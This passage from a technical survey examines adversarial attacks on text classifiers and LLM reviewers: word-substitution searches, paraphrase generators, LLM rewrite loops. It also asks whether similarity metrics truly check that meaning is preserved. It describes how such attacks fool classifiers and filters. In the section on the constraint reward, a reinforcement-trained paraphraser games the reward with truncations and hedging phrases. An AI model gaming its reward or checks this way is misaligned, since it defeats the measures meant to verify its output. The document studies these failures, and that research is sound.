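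Chiang and Lee argue that the scores are high because most sentence encoders are not trained to tell apart sentences that share nearly all their words. In a 15-word window with one swap, 14 words are the same. Comparing whole sentences instead of windows raised the scores further. Two stronger general-purpose encoders, one trained on a billion pairs of texts, gave similar results. Two smaller encoders, tuned on sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity, separated opposites from synonyms better on average, though at least one still confused right and wrong word senses. A better encoder would therefore help with part of the problem, but its size is not what makes it better.

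The sentence filter can be loosened further by comparing each new sentence with the version before the latest swap instead of with the original. The TextAttack library's version of BAE does this, with a cosine threshold of 0.936, which is an angle of about 21 degrees. Two swaps that push the embedding in the same direction could leave the text about 41 degrees from the original, a cosine of 0.75, and a third could lower the cosine to 0.47, even though every swap passes the test. Swaps will rarely line up this way, but such a filter sets no firm limit on total drift. TextFooler's pseudocode also compares each sentence with the previous version, although the paper's prose describes a comparison with the original.

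### Why stricter thresholds favour inflected forms

Raising the threshold of a filter that lets bad substitutions through removes synonyms first and leaves inflected forms, because a form such as "recommends" is usually closer to "recommend" than any true synonym is. This is why the figure of 0.433 in the table is below 0.5. The sentence filter has the same bias, since inflected forms also had the highest sentence similarity of all the types that Chiang and Lee tried.

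TFAdjusted, a stricter version of TextFooler, requires a word similarity of 0.9 and a sentence similarity of 0.98. Against the BERT classifier, 43.2% of its swaps were other forms of the same word, compared with 5.0% for TextFooler. In one news item it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". The reader can still follow the story, so these swaps keep the meaning far better than "bailiwick" does, but they are ungrammatical.

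TFAdjusted also uses a grammar checker, LanguageTool, but the checker misses many errors. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it had found no errors and changed the verbs by rules designed to make each item ungrammatical. They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per item, but the checker found an average of only 0.97 errors per item. For example, it found no error in "IBM to hires even more new workers". An attack that tries many candidates and keeps whatever passes will collect the errors that the checker misses. Chiang and Lee conclude that TFAdjusted exposes a weakness in LanguageTool as well as in the classifier.

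### WordNet as the standard

The audit judges swaps by WordNet's synonym sets, so it can accept bad swaps and reject good ones. A synonym with the right sense may still not fit the words around it. For example, "I highly commend it" counts as correct but sounds odd. Chiang and Lee acknowledge this kind of failure and regard being a WordNet synonym as a minimum requirement.

That is too strict in some cases. For "sets" in "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date", BERT's reconstruction proposes "announces". The two words are not synonyms, but the new headline means nearly the same thing, and according to the article the team "officially announced" the date. About nine tenths of the words in the lists fall outside Chiang and Lee's named categories, and they did not ask people to judge these words. They invite readers to look through the examples, most of which are plainly unrelated words, so I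 doubt that human judges would accept more than a small part.

The software that picks the intended sense can also make mistakes. WordNet divides some words into very fine senses, so a swap between two neighbouring senses can count as wrong even when few readers would object. PWWS changed "Around the world" to "Around the cosmos", which shifts the meaning from the planet to everything that exists. This changes the meaning much less than replacing "blood" with "lineage", so the 75.4% includes errors of very different severity. The audit also covers only English.

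### Searching for the fewest changes

An attack can reduce the risk of changing a text's meaning by substituting fewer words. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents TAMPERS, a method that first finds an adversarial text by greedy substitution. It then restores the least important of the changed words and runs a genetic algorithm over the words still open to change, looking for another combination that fools the classifier. If it finds one, it restores the next word and searches again. It stops when no combination works.

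On long movie reviews, TAMPERS changed 2.3% of the words, compared with 8.7% for TextFooler and 5.1% for PWWS. It fooled the BERT classifier slightly more often than either and had a higher similarity score (93.5, against 91.4 for TextFooler and 87.9 for PWWS). On restaurant and business reviews, it changed fewer words than BERT-Attack (4.3% against 6.8%) but had a slightly lower similarity score (89.1 against 89.7).

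The number of words an attack changes does not show whether it preserves the meaning. Zhao and colleagues present their method, TAMPERS, with a review that begins "A good film with a solid pedigree". TextFooler changed five words, among them "camera" to "camcorder". TAMPERS changed one, and the result begins "A harmless film with a solid pedigree". This is the fewest changes among the four attacks they compare, but only TAMPERS replaced the reviewer's praise with something close to a put-down. An attack that may change only one word is likely to change the word that most affects the label, just as "never" was enough to reverse the film review in the first section.

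### Treating success and imperceptibility as separate objectives

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, trace the excess changes to what attacks maximise. Most maximise damage to the classifier's confidence and treat similarity as a hurdle at best. Their attack, HydraText, tracks three quantities:

- success, which is 1 minus the confidence in the correct label, or exactly 1 once the label flips
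- the number of changed words, where fewer is better
- the similarity between the sentence embeddings of the rewrite and the original

Because success is fixed at 1 after a flip, the search gains nothing by doing further damage. HydraText also doesn't have to decide how many changed words a given gain in success is worth, because it keeps a collection of texts and drops one only when another is at least as good on both success and number of changes, with ties broken by similarity.

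Suppose the collection holds a successful text with four changed words and a failed one with two. The failed text stays because it has fewer changes. If one more swap in it flips the label, the new text succeeds with three changes and replaces the one with four. At each step, HydraText can also restore an original word or exchange one substitute for another, whereas TextFooler never undoes a swap.

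HydraText is most fairly compared with PSO, an earlier attack that searches the same kind of candidates but optimises only for success. Against BERT on one-sentence movie reviews, HydraText succeeded on 86.1% of texts and PSO on 84.6%. HydraText changed 10.8% of the words and PSO 11.2%, and average similarity to the original was 0.70 for HydraText and 0.62 for PSO. HydraText's higher similarity is partly due to its optimising the same encoder score that Liu and colleagues report. Better evidence comes from five volunteers who labelled the rewrites. Their majority label matched the original's for 77.78% of HydraText's texts and 66.67% of PSO's.

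The outputs fit those figures. Where PSO changed "as saccharine as it is disposable" to "convenient", HydraText chose "expendable". But it also changed "a terrific date movie" to "a glamorous date movie", which loses most of the praise. A better search can only find the best word already on the list. HydraText also needs about 1,320 queries to the classifier for a long review, compared with 220 for TextFooler.

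### Word substitution in 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks still use the same sources. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) includes a baseline that replaces words with WordNet synonyms of the same part of speech. That check allows "urge" to replace "recommend", since both are verbs. Chiang and Lee's first piece of advice to designers was to identify a word's sense before using WordNet to replace the word.

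*HQA-VLAttack* (2026), which attacks models that match images with text, uses counter-fitted neighbours rather than a masked model's predictions because they keep the meaning more consistently. It falls back on BERT-Attack's method for words missing from the embedding table. The audit supports this preference, although the counter-fitted neighbours included only 0.22 right-sense synonyms per 30 candidates. *Semantic-Preserving Prompt Hijacking* (2025) works on the filter instead. It measures similarity at checkpoints as the rewrite grows and adjusts the list of candidates accordingly.

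Researchers also still treat high similarity scores as proof of fidelity. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) uses TextFooler and BERT-Attack to test language models that review scientific papers. It reports similarities of 0.989 and 0.983 on BERTScore, a metric that matches the embeddings of words in the two texts, and concludes that the attacks maintain the meaning. TextFooler changed about 8% of the words and BERT-Attack about 14%. With so much of the text unchanged, one would expect a high score whether or not the new words were synonyms.

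The largest change in method is to train the attacker. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, use reinforcement learning to teach a small part of a BERT model which substitutions work against a particular classifier. The training reward is

r = α × (fall in confidence) + (1 − α) × (sentence similarity)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. Unlike a threshold, this reward has no minimum for similarity. With α at 0.5, a swap that lowers confidence by a further 0.5 and similarity by 0.3 still earns a higher reward. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the trained attacker brought accuracy down to about 2% within 20 queries per text.

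In the example that Chen, Zhang and colleagues show, the attacker replaced the full stop after "people" with the letter "g", and the classifier's answer changed from "follows" to "neutral". Any reader can still tell what "peopleg" means, so this is a real error. An attack restricted to synonyms could not have found it.

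## Experiments with generators that rewrite whole sentences

Swapping words one at a time leaves most of a sentence's structure in place, so it will hardly ever turn the film review from the first section into "I'd be happy to see this movie once more; the story is in no hurry". A generator that writes a whole new sentence can. It writes word by word, giving each possible next word a probability that depends on the original sentence and on the words written so far. The output words don't have to match the input words one for one, so the phrasing and order can change freely, but a clause can also disappear or a new claim can be added. Many generators simply repeat their input, which is the easiest way to avoid such changes in meaning.

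### Back-translation

Back-translation uses a translation model to translate a sentence into another language and then back. *Backtranslation and paraphrasing in the LLM era?* (2025) says the result differs from the original because languages have different structures and because translations are imperfect. Some of the variation is therefore error. Translation models also favour common words, which makes the output repetitive and loses subtle details. For instance, "saccharine", "sugary" and "syrupy" might all come back as "sweet".

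Round-trip translation can change a sentence's meaning even when both translations are correct. Thompson and Post (2020), in *Paraphrase Generation as Zero-Shot Multilingual Translation*, give the example "She went to the store". The Turkish version, "O mağazaya gitti", uses a pronoun that covers both "he" and "she", so a correct translation back into English may begin with "He". Any distinction that the middle language does not make can be lost this way. Going through several languages reduces the risk but complicates the system. *Zero-Shot Paraphrase Generation with Multilingual Language Models* (2019) reports that round-trip translation sometimes caused serious drift in meaning.

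These errors also affect paraphrase models that don't translate. ParaBank 2 contains 50 million English sentence pairs, made by translating the Czech half of a Czech–English collection into English and pairing each result with the existing English sentence. If some pairs differ in a detail that the Czech left open, a model trained on them learns to treat changing that detail as a valid paraphrase.

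### Why accurate generators copy

The generator in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad, 2019) compresses a sentence into a list of numbers, shifts the numbers slightly, and has a decoder turn them back into a sentence. The decoder is trained partly to reproduce the input. Dia and colleagues observed that the more accurate the decoder became, the harder it was to produce a different sentence with the same meaning. This makes sense, because reconstruction training penalizes any departure from the input, even a faithful paraphrase.

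A small shift in the numbers representing a sentence may leave it unchanged, and a large one can produce nonsense. Medium-sized shifts often kept the sentence's form but changed a fact, as when "There are four dogs" became "There are five dogs". Dia and colleagues had people compare 20 rewrites with their originals, and people judged the two similar in 60.4% of their answers.

Thompson and Post met the same tendency in a multilingual translation model that they told to "translate" from English into English. The most probable English sentence with the meaning of the input is usually the input, so the model mostly returned copies or near copies. Their remedy was to choose the output y that maximises

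p(y | M(x)) − α × S(x, y)

where M(x) is the meaning of the input x, S measures how many word sequences the two sentences share, and α sets how strongly the generator avoids them. In practice, they lower the log probability of any word that would complete a sequence of n words from the input, by α × n⁴. With α at 0.003, reusing a single word costs almost nothing. Completing a run of four words cuts the last word's probability to about 35% of what it was, once the penalties for the shorter runs inside it are added. When Thompson and Post penalised all lengths equally, the model avoided every word of the input and wrote awkward sentences.

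They tested three values of α on 200 news sentences. In one about economic statistics, even the lowest value changed "warehousing" to "storage", and the highest also changed the tense, from "are recorded" to "were recorded". Human ratings of meaning and grammar fell as α rose. At the middle value, the output overlapped with the input as much as that of a model trained on ParaBank 2, but readers rated its meaning closer to the original (87.5 out of 100, against 81.0). At least part of the ParaBank model's loss of meaning was therefore avoidable.

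*Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence* (2021) rewrites a sentence in several rounds and uses a second model to turn each paraphrase back into the original. If the second model succeeds, the paraphrase has presumably kept the meaning. But a copy is the easiest text to turn back, so this check tends to encourage the paraphraser to copy. To counter this, the paper also trains the second model on real paraphrases.

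Another way to prevent copying is to fix the new sentence's structure in advance. In 2018, Iyyer and colleagues built a network that paraphrases a sentence to fit a parse template, an outline of the new sentence's grammar. The meaning can drift when the content doesn't suit the template. If the template begins with a subordinate clause, the film review might become "Although the plot takes its time, I would gladly watch this film again", which turns the slow plot into a fault.

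### How decoding moves the output

Decoding turns a model's word probabilities into a sentence. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) compared four decoding methods, each producing 48 rewrites of a text. Sampling picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. Beam search keeps the most probable partial sentences and extends them in parallel. The other two methods are versions of diverse beam search, which splits the partial sentences into groups and encourages the groups to differ. The low-diversity version uses six groups, and the high-diversity version uses 48.

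The table shows rewrites of a fragment from a negative film review, "suffers from unlikable characters and a self-conscious sense of its own quirky hipness". The first column of examples comes from an ordinary paraphrase model, and the second from the same model after Roth and colleagues trained it to fool a sentiment classifier. The last column gives the attack success rate on film reviews before and after that training, for the better of two training settings.

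| Decoding | Before training | After training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | "an in-your-face sense of quirky hipness" | "Unlikable characters may even have a self-conscious hipness" | 30.6% → 46.8% |
| Beam search | near copies, such as "hip-ness" for "hipness" | near copies that end in "but there is something" | 14.5% → 85.5% |
| Low-diversity beam search | "there is a lack of likeable characters and a fear of its own eccentricity" | "It comes from unlikable characters but includes a sense of its own quirky hipness" | 20.6% → 57.7% |
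| High-diversity beam search | "shows an unlikely character with an unrequited feeling of hipster" | "it will have to suffer from unlikable characters but often quirky hipness" | 24.5% → 66.0% |

Before training, beam search stayed closest to the original and exposed the fewest errors. The more varied methods exposed more errors but also produced sentences with "an unlikely character". After training, beam search had the highest success rate. The most probable sentences were now the ones that training had rewarded, and many were small variations on a single trick.

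### The constraint reward

Roth and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning. It writes a paraphrase, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring text more probable. With their settings filled in, the reward is

r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 × δ × V))

V is the fall in the classifier's confidence in the correct label. δ is 1 if the paraphrase passes every constraint and 0 if it fails any of them. To pass, a paraphrase must meet these conditions:

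- A model that compares the two texts gives a probability below 0.2 that the paraphrase contradicts the original.
- The cosine similarity of the two sentence embeddings is at least 0.8.
- A grammar model gives a probability of at least 0.5 that the sentence is acceptable.
- The lengths differ by no more than 30 characters.
- The paraphrase does not add a linking phrase such as "however" at the start or end.

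A separate penalty discourages the model from moving too far from the original paraphrase model's word probabilities.

Because δ is all or nothing, a similarity of 0.80 gives the same reward as 0.99. The reward stops increasing once confidence has fallen by 10/35, or about 0.29. The generator can therefore maximize its reward with text that lowers confidence by that much and only just satisfies each constraint, whether or not a reader would accept it.

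The model did this in several ways during training. The original of one review said that the film *Safe Conduct*, "however ambitious and well-intentioned", misses its mark as entertainment. One output stopped after "well-intentioned", leaving out the criticism. A test for contradiction can easily miss an omission like this because it contradicts nothing. Other outputs added phone numbers, repeated phrases or put part of the sentence into French. Roth and colleagues introduced the last two constraints after seeing very short outputs and outputs softened with "although" and "nonetheless". The beam-search model then ended its film-review rewrites with "but there is something", which softens the criticism in much the same way without using the forbidden phrases.

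In financial news, where the label records whether a sentence is good or bad news for investors, training raised the attack success rate with beam search from 11.3% to 88.1%. The strongest word-level attack in the comparison reached 91.2%, but it needed an average of 1,331 queries to the classifier, compared with 48 for the trained model. One sentence announcing that a company would cut up to ten jobs became a statement that it would "see success in reducing" them.

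Three of the paper's authors checked rewrites of 41 financial texts without knowing which method had produced them. By majority vote, the rewrites kept the original label in 59% of cases for the trained model, 50% for the strongest word-level attack and 100% for the untrained paraphrase model. With the low-diversity beam search used in this check, the trained model had an attack success rate of about 80%, which multiplied by 59% gives a rough valid success rate of 47%. The untrained model's rate was between 11% and 21%, depending on the decoding method. Training therefore produced more valid examples, although successful rewrites became much less likely to keep the original label.

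### The critique score in Rewrite and Rollback

Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues (2021), in *R&R*, developed an attack that rewrites a sentence in small steps instead of training a generator. It blanks out three neighbouring words, asks BERT to fill the space with two to four words, and decides whether to keep the result. This can happen up to 200 times, so little of the original wording need survive. The decision depends on a critique score, shown here with the paper's settings:

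C(x′) = 5 × min(0, 1 − ppl(x′)/ppl(x)) + 20 × min(0, s(x, x′) − 0.95) + 2 × min(0, log p(wrong) − log p(correct))

The first term penalises text that is less fluent than the original, as measured by perplexity (ppl), which is high when a language model assigns the text low probability. The second term penalises similarity below 0.95. The third penalises a rewrite that the classifier still labels correctly. In this term, p(wrong) is the probability of the most likely wrong label. The best possible score is 0. The attack keeps any change that raises the score. If a change lowers the score, the attack keeps it with probability e^(new score − old score), so it can accept a worse sentence that may lead to a better one later.

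If a classifier with two labels is 90% confident in the correct one, the third term is about −4.4, and a rewrite that flips the label removes this penalty. A fall in similarity from 0.95 to 0.73 would subtract the same 4.4 points, but similarity can stay much higher than that when the meaning changes. Morris's rewrite about two women "standing down" scored 0.93, which would subtract only 0.4 points here. Xu and colleagues counted a final text as successful only if its similarity was above 0.95, but they measured this with the same encoder that guided the search, so a change in meaning that the encoder doesn't detect passes both the search and the final check.

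The 2022 version of the paper added the rollback step. Every ten rewrites, the attack restores each original word it can without undoing the classifier's error. Without rollback, the attack succeeded less often under strict similarity limits because unnecessary changes built up. BERT tends to put the original word back when one word is blanked out, and is more likely to write something dissimilar when four are. Blanking out three words worked best under most similarity limits.

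The next table compares Rewrite and Rollback (R&R) with CLARE, the gap-filling attack from the previous section, when both attack a BERT classifier. Crowd workers rated how strongly they agreed that a rewrite had the same meaning as its original, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Texts | CLARE success | R&R success | CLARE meaning | R&R meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 28.8% | 54.1% | 3.75 | 4.12 |
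| Film reviews | 48.4% | 63.4% | 2.44 | 3.48 |
| Questions | 2.5% | 10.8% | 3.00 | 3.59 |
| Hate speech | 31.0% | 55.3% | 3.89 | 3.59 |
| Fake news | 48.9% | 57.0% | 3.67 | 3.81 |

R&R had more successes on every kind of text and better ratings on four of the five. Some of its rewrites are convincing, such as "What is the technique of die-casting?" for "What is die-casting?". On film reviews, the encoder gave the two attacks average similarities of 0.97 and 0.98, but readers' ratings of them differed by more than a point. The encoder's average for R&R's hate speech was also 0.98, but readers judged that both rival attacks preserved meaning better. Xu and colleagues suspect that noisy text from Twitter distorted the automatic measures.

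### Language models that revise after feedback

Large language models can paraphrase without special training, so researchers can put one in a loop with a checker. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) tested two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. In each run, the same model wrote the rewrites, classified them and scored their similarity to the original from 1 to 10. If a rewrite failed to fool the classifier or scored below a set threshold, the model received this feedback and tried again, for up to eight rounds. The table gives attack success rates at two thresholds.

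| Texts | GPT-4o, threshold 5 | GPT-4o, threshold 7 | Llama, threshold 5 | Llama, threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 48.5% | 51.5% | 62.9% | 40.6% |
| Hate speech | 94.6% | 96.8% | 98.9% | 96.6% |
| Toxic comments | 73.0% | 69.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| False news claims | 70.9% | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 lowered the average success rate from 72% to 69% for GPT-4o and from 87% to 79% for Llama. GPT-4o's rate rose slightly in some cases, which Sultana and colleagues attribute to differences between runs. On the ten-point scale, Llama gave dissimilar pairs 1 or 2 and similar pairs 6 or more, but never 3, 4 or 5, so every threshold from 3 to 6 lets through the same rewrites.

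A high similarity score did not guarantee that a rewrite kept the original meaning. In a simpler version of the attack, many successful spam rewrites contained only short fragments of the original, but Llama still rated them as very similar. For false news, the rewriting model sometimes invented a scenario and still got a high score. In one example, it changed the claim that a congressman "is responsible for" a federal loan guarantee to say that he "supported" it, which would need a separate fact-check.

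The hate speech figures are especially hard to interpret. One tweet rated a woman on a scale of 1 to 10 and called her a "bitch", which the rewrite replaced with "this person". A classifier that no longer labels the tweet hateful may well be right, and Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that their rewrites were often less aggressive. Llama's hate speech rewrites averaged 7.7 out of 10 on its own similarity scale, but their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.10. The two scores can hardly both be right, and the success rates depend entirely on Llama's score.

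Human ratings of another task are more encouraging. In *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Kaneko, 2026), three doctoral students compared 64 rewritten paper abstracts with their originals, on a scale from 0 (completely different meaning) to 2 (the same meaning). Ordinary paraphrases averaged 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5 from the three raters. Paraphrases selected by an attack that required a minimum similarity score averaged 1.7, 1.7 and 1.8. An attack with no requirement to preserve meaning averaged only 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5. A rater whose scores averaged 1.7 with no zeros still saw a partial change of meaning in three abstracts out of ten.

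### People and a language model on the same task

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, compared human and model rewrites using a classifier that labels personal stories as truthful or deceptive. They asked 330 people and the language model Llama 3.3 to rewrite stories to make a deceptive one look truthful or a truthful one look deceptive. Both had to keep the meaning and roughly the length, and saw the classifier's response after each of up to ten attempts. This task avoids the difficulty with hate speech because rewording a story does not change whether it is a lie.

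Another 349 people then read three-sentence summaries of the original stories and rated how realistically each version followed from its summary. The human rewrites were rated lower than the originals, so Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 lowest-rated of the remaining 293. The model's rewrites were not rated lower, so they kept all 278 that had met the length limit. In an earlier experiment with word substitutions, from 2021, checks on meaning and grammar instead ruled out far more of the automated rewrites than of the human ones.

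A three-sentence summary covers only the outline of a story. In the example from Pfründer and colleagues, the writer picks up a niece at about 9 a.m. and forgets about dieting to eat waffles. The human rewrite keeps both details, but the model's version omits them and adds that the day was perfect for creating "lasting memories". Both versions could realistically follow from a summary about a happy breakfast with a niece. This test is looser than bidirectional entailment, which would have caught the missing details.

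People succeeded about equally often in both directions, making 52.7% of lies look true and 52.2% of truths look like lies. The model succeeded with 90.6% of lies and 4.2% of truths. To find out why, Pfründer and colleagues also asked it for a single plain paraphrase, without mentioning deception. This made 35.4% of lies look true, compared with 53.8% for the first attempt under the adversarial instructions. In either case, fewer than 1% of truths came to look like lies. The model's style evidently resembles that of stories this classifier labels true, so its rewriting makes a story more likely to be labelled true whatever the aim. Llama 3.3 changed most of the linguistic features in the study more than people did, but the errors it exposed were almost all lies labelled as true.

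### Better rewriters still depend on the checker

Kaneko's raters found that ordinary paraphrases by language models mostly kept the meaning of whole abstracts, which neither back-translation nor word substitution does reliably. When a researcher only wants a faithful rewrite in different words, a better generator therefore removes much of the trade-off between copying the original wording and changing its meaning.

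An attack also selects rewrites for the errors they cause, which favours changes in meaning that the checker misses. The earlier example with 1,000 candidates assumed a rewriter that kept the meaning 95% of the time, yet 40 of the 59 counted successes were false. If the rewriter improves to 99% and everything else stays the same, about 20 successes are real and 8 are false. Against the stronger classifier, which errs on 0.2% of faithful rewrites, about 2 are real and 8 are still false.

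Even this assumes that the generator does not adapt to the checker. The share of cases in which Roth and colleagues' paraphrase model kept the label fell from 100% before training to 59% afterwards, although every counted success had passed the same constraints. Kaneko's selected paraphrases show that searching for successes need not lower fidelity. But only human readers could judge whether it had, because the generated text had already passed the automatic check.

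## Tests of the metrics for preserved meaning

The attacks and generators described so far rely on some score to reject rewrites that change the meaning. Researchers can test such a score on pairs of sentences whose relation they know. Cao (2025) does this in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters gave the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" a similarity of 0.96 out of 1. The negation, "Polar bear DNA may not help fight obesity", adds a single word. A metric for preserved meaning should score the paraphrase higher than the negation, but several common metrics score the negation higher.

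| Metric | Score for the negation | Score for the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0 |
| chrF | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Cosine similarity, nine encoders | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| BERTScore | high (expected) | lower (expected) |
| BLEURT | too high (expected) | uncertain |
| Bidirectional entailment | rejected (expected) | probably rejected |
| Judge model | low to middling (expected) | high (expected) |

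The BLEU and chrF scores follow from the formulas below, and the cosines come from Cao. The other rows are predictions based on how each metric works and on published scores for similar pairs.

### Word overlap

BLEU, a metric for machine translation, counts shared runs of words. For runs of one, two, three and four words, it takes the share of the rewrite's runs that also occur in the original. With these shares as p₁ to p₄, the score is

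BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where b falls below 1 if the rewrite is shorter than the original. Seven of the negated headline's eight words are in the original, so p₁ is 7/8. The longer runs give 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. The product of all four is 1/16, and its fourth root is 0.5. The paraphrase shares five words with the original but no run of three, so its BLEU is 0, or slightly more in software that replaces zeros with small numbers.

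chrF counts runs of one to six characters. Precision P is the share of the rewrite's runs that occur in the original, and recall R is the share of the original's runs that occur in the rewrite. After averaging each over the six lengths, the usual version computes

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives recall more weight. The negation has a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.91. For the paraphrase they are 0.39 and 0.53.

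Neither formula accounts for which words matter. Both metrics measure surface variation, and their scores are high when the wording changes little, so a filter based on them would favour near copies. They are still useful alongside metrics based on neural networks, because the two kinds make different mistakes.

### Sentence encoders

In Cao's example, eight of the nine encoders gave the negation a higher cosine than the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95. Cao also took a large set of sentence pairs that people had scored for similarity, and used encoders to compare each first sentence with its partner and with its own negation. The encoders placed the negation closer than the partner in nearly a quarter of cases where people had rated the pair at 0.8 or above, and in about half of cases where the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8.

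The scale that people used for these ratings partly explains the result. Sentences that are "roughly equivalent" but differ in some important information get 0.6, so two sentences can score fairly high largely because they share a topic. This makes the scale a poor basis for a fidelity filter, though it suits a search engine, since someone looking for articles on polar bears and obesity wants both headlines.

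Other papers also report that encoders score a sentence and its negation as similar. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) gives "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" as a pair with high cosine similarity. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), one encoder rated a correct answer and its negation as more alike than almost any other pair in the comparison. Chiang and Lee's encoder test, described earlier, had similar results when a few words were replaced with their opposites.

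Encoders do even worse with numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 encoders questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers, such as one with a 20% stake and one with 5%. An encoder was right if the correct answer had the higher cosine similarity to the question. Average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56% and older designs 51%. On four-digit whole numbers, the average was exactly at chance. These results suggest that a cosine threshold offers little protection against a changed dose or price. They do not prove that an encoder would give "20%" and "5%" identical embeddings, because the task requires some arithmetic.

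Text length also makes it hard to justify a single similarity threshold for all texts. In *destroR*, a benchmark of attacks on Bangla sentiment classifiers, Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025) require a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 from LaBSE, a multilingual encoder. They warn that LaBSE can overestimate preserved meaning in very short Bangla texts, and their data includes many short social media comments, but they had no people check the rewrites. In one successful attack they show, the original is three words long and, as they acknowledge, the paraphrase changed its meaning. Very long texts are also a problem because, as Morris points out, swapping one word changes the score less as the input grows.

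### BERTScore and BLEURT

BERTScore compares words instead of whole sentences. A language model gives each word an embedding that depends on its context, and the metric pairs each word with its most similar word in the other sentence. Recall is the average of these best cosines over the original's words, and precision is the average over the rewrite's. The score is usually

F = 2PR / (P + R)

In the negated headline, every original word has an obvious match. As an invented example, suppose that these seven pairs each have a cosine of 0.97 and that the best match for "not" has a cosine of 0.50. Precision is then 0.91, recall is 0.97 and the score is 0.94. With the same cosines, adding "not" to a 40-word sentence would lower the score by less than 0.01.

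BLEURT learns to score text from human ratings, mostly of machine translations. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) explains that a BERT model reads the reference and the candidate together, and a final layer turns the result into one number, usually between 0 and 1. The training data probably contains few translation errors that simply reverse the meaning, so it gives BLEURT little basis for learning that "not" matters more than most words. In the paper's example, a version called BLEURT-20 gave 0.67 to a sentence that both paraphrased and negated its reference.

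Anschütz and colleagues also used a benchmark of translations with planted errors. The table shows how sensitive each metric was to the errors, and larger numbers mean greater sensitivity. MPNet is a sentence encoder, and the last column shows results for the same encoder after they trained it on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased pairs.

| Planted error | BLEURT-20 | MPNet | MPNet after negation training |
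|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Name replaced | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Everything in lower case | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Number replaced | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

BLEURT-20's scores changed more when text was put in lower case, which doesn't alter the meaning here, than when a number was wrong. Shuffling a whole sentence had a clear effect, but in a separate test that swapped words more gradually, MPNet and a small version of BLEURT were largely insensitive to the changes. This matters for pairs such as "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse", which use the same words but differ in meaning.

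Training on negation helped the encoder detect negation and opposites, but it did not help with numbers, and the encoder's reaction to a replaced name fell by two thirds. The retrained encoder also got worse at finding relevant documents, with its average score falling from 43.1 to 36.1. Cao expected this kind of loss and therefore leaves the encoder unchanged, giving more weight to the entries of the embedding that best separate paraphrases from negations. Tasks where negation matters use the reweighted embedding, and other tasks use the original. A researcher who needs a fidelity filter can accept poor document search, but the failure to detect changed numbers is more serious.

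### Bidirectional entailment

An entailment model estimates the probabilities that the second of two texts follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A test that requires entailment should catch the negated headline, because neither version follows from the other. A test that checks only for contradictions is less reliable, because "may help" and "may not help" can both be true, so an accurate model could find no contradiction.

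The "polar bear study" in the paraphrase need not be about DNA, so the original headline does not follow from the paraphrase, and a strict model would reject a rewrite that people rated at 0.96. Unlike encoders, which tend to accept bad paraphrases, bidirectional entailment therefore tends to discard good ones.

Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, use the method to study whether language models change their answers to medical questions when only the wording changes. Cosine similarity worried them because "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" can score as very similar. With e(a → b) as the probability that b follows from a, a rewrite x′ of a question x passes one entailment model if

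e(x → x′) ≥ 0.85 and e(x′ → x) ≥ 0.85

and if the probability of contradiction stays below a set limit in both directions. At least two of three entailment models must pass it. Only one of the three had training on clinical text, so the two general models can outvote it.

GPT-4o-mini rewrote each of 200 questions ten times, with instructions not to change any clinical facts. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,776 passed the entailment test. Two judge models and a clinician then reviewed those, and the clinician, who had the final decision, rejected 15, leaving 1,761. The judge models' approval is weaker evidence than the clinician's because Alkaeed and colleagues had also used the models' answers to choose the threshold of 0.85.

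A precision of over 99% is excellent, but nobody reviewed the 224 rewrites that failed the entailment test. The study therefore cannot show how much of the precision came from the test and how much from a generator that rarely changed the meaning. If 98% of the 2,000 rewrites were faithful before the test, it removed 25 bad rewrites and about 199 good ones. That loss may be acceptable for a benchmark that only needs clean examples.

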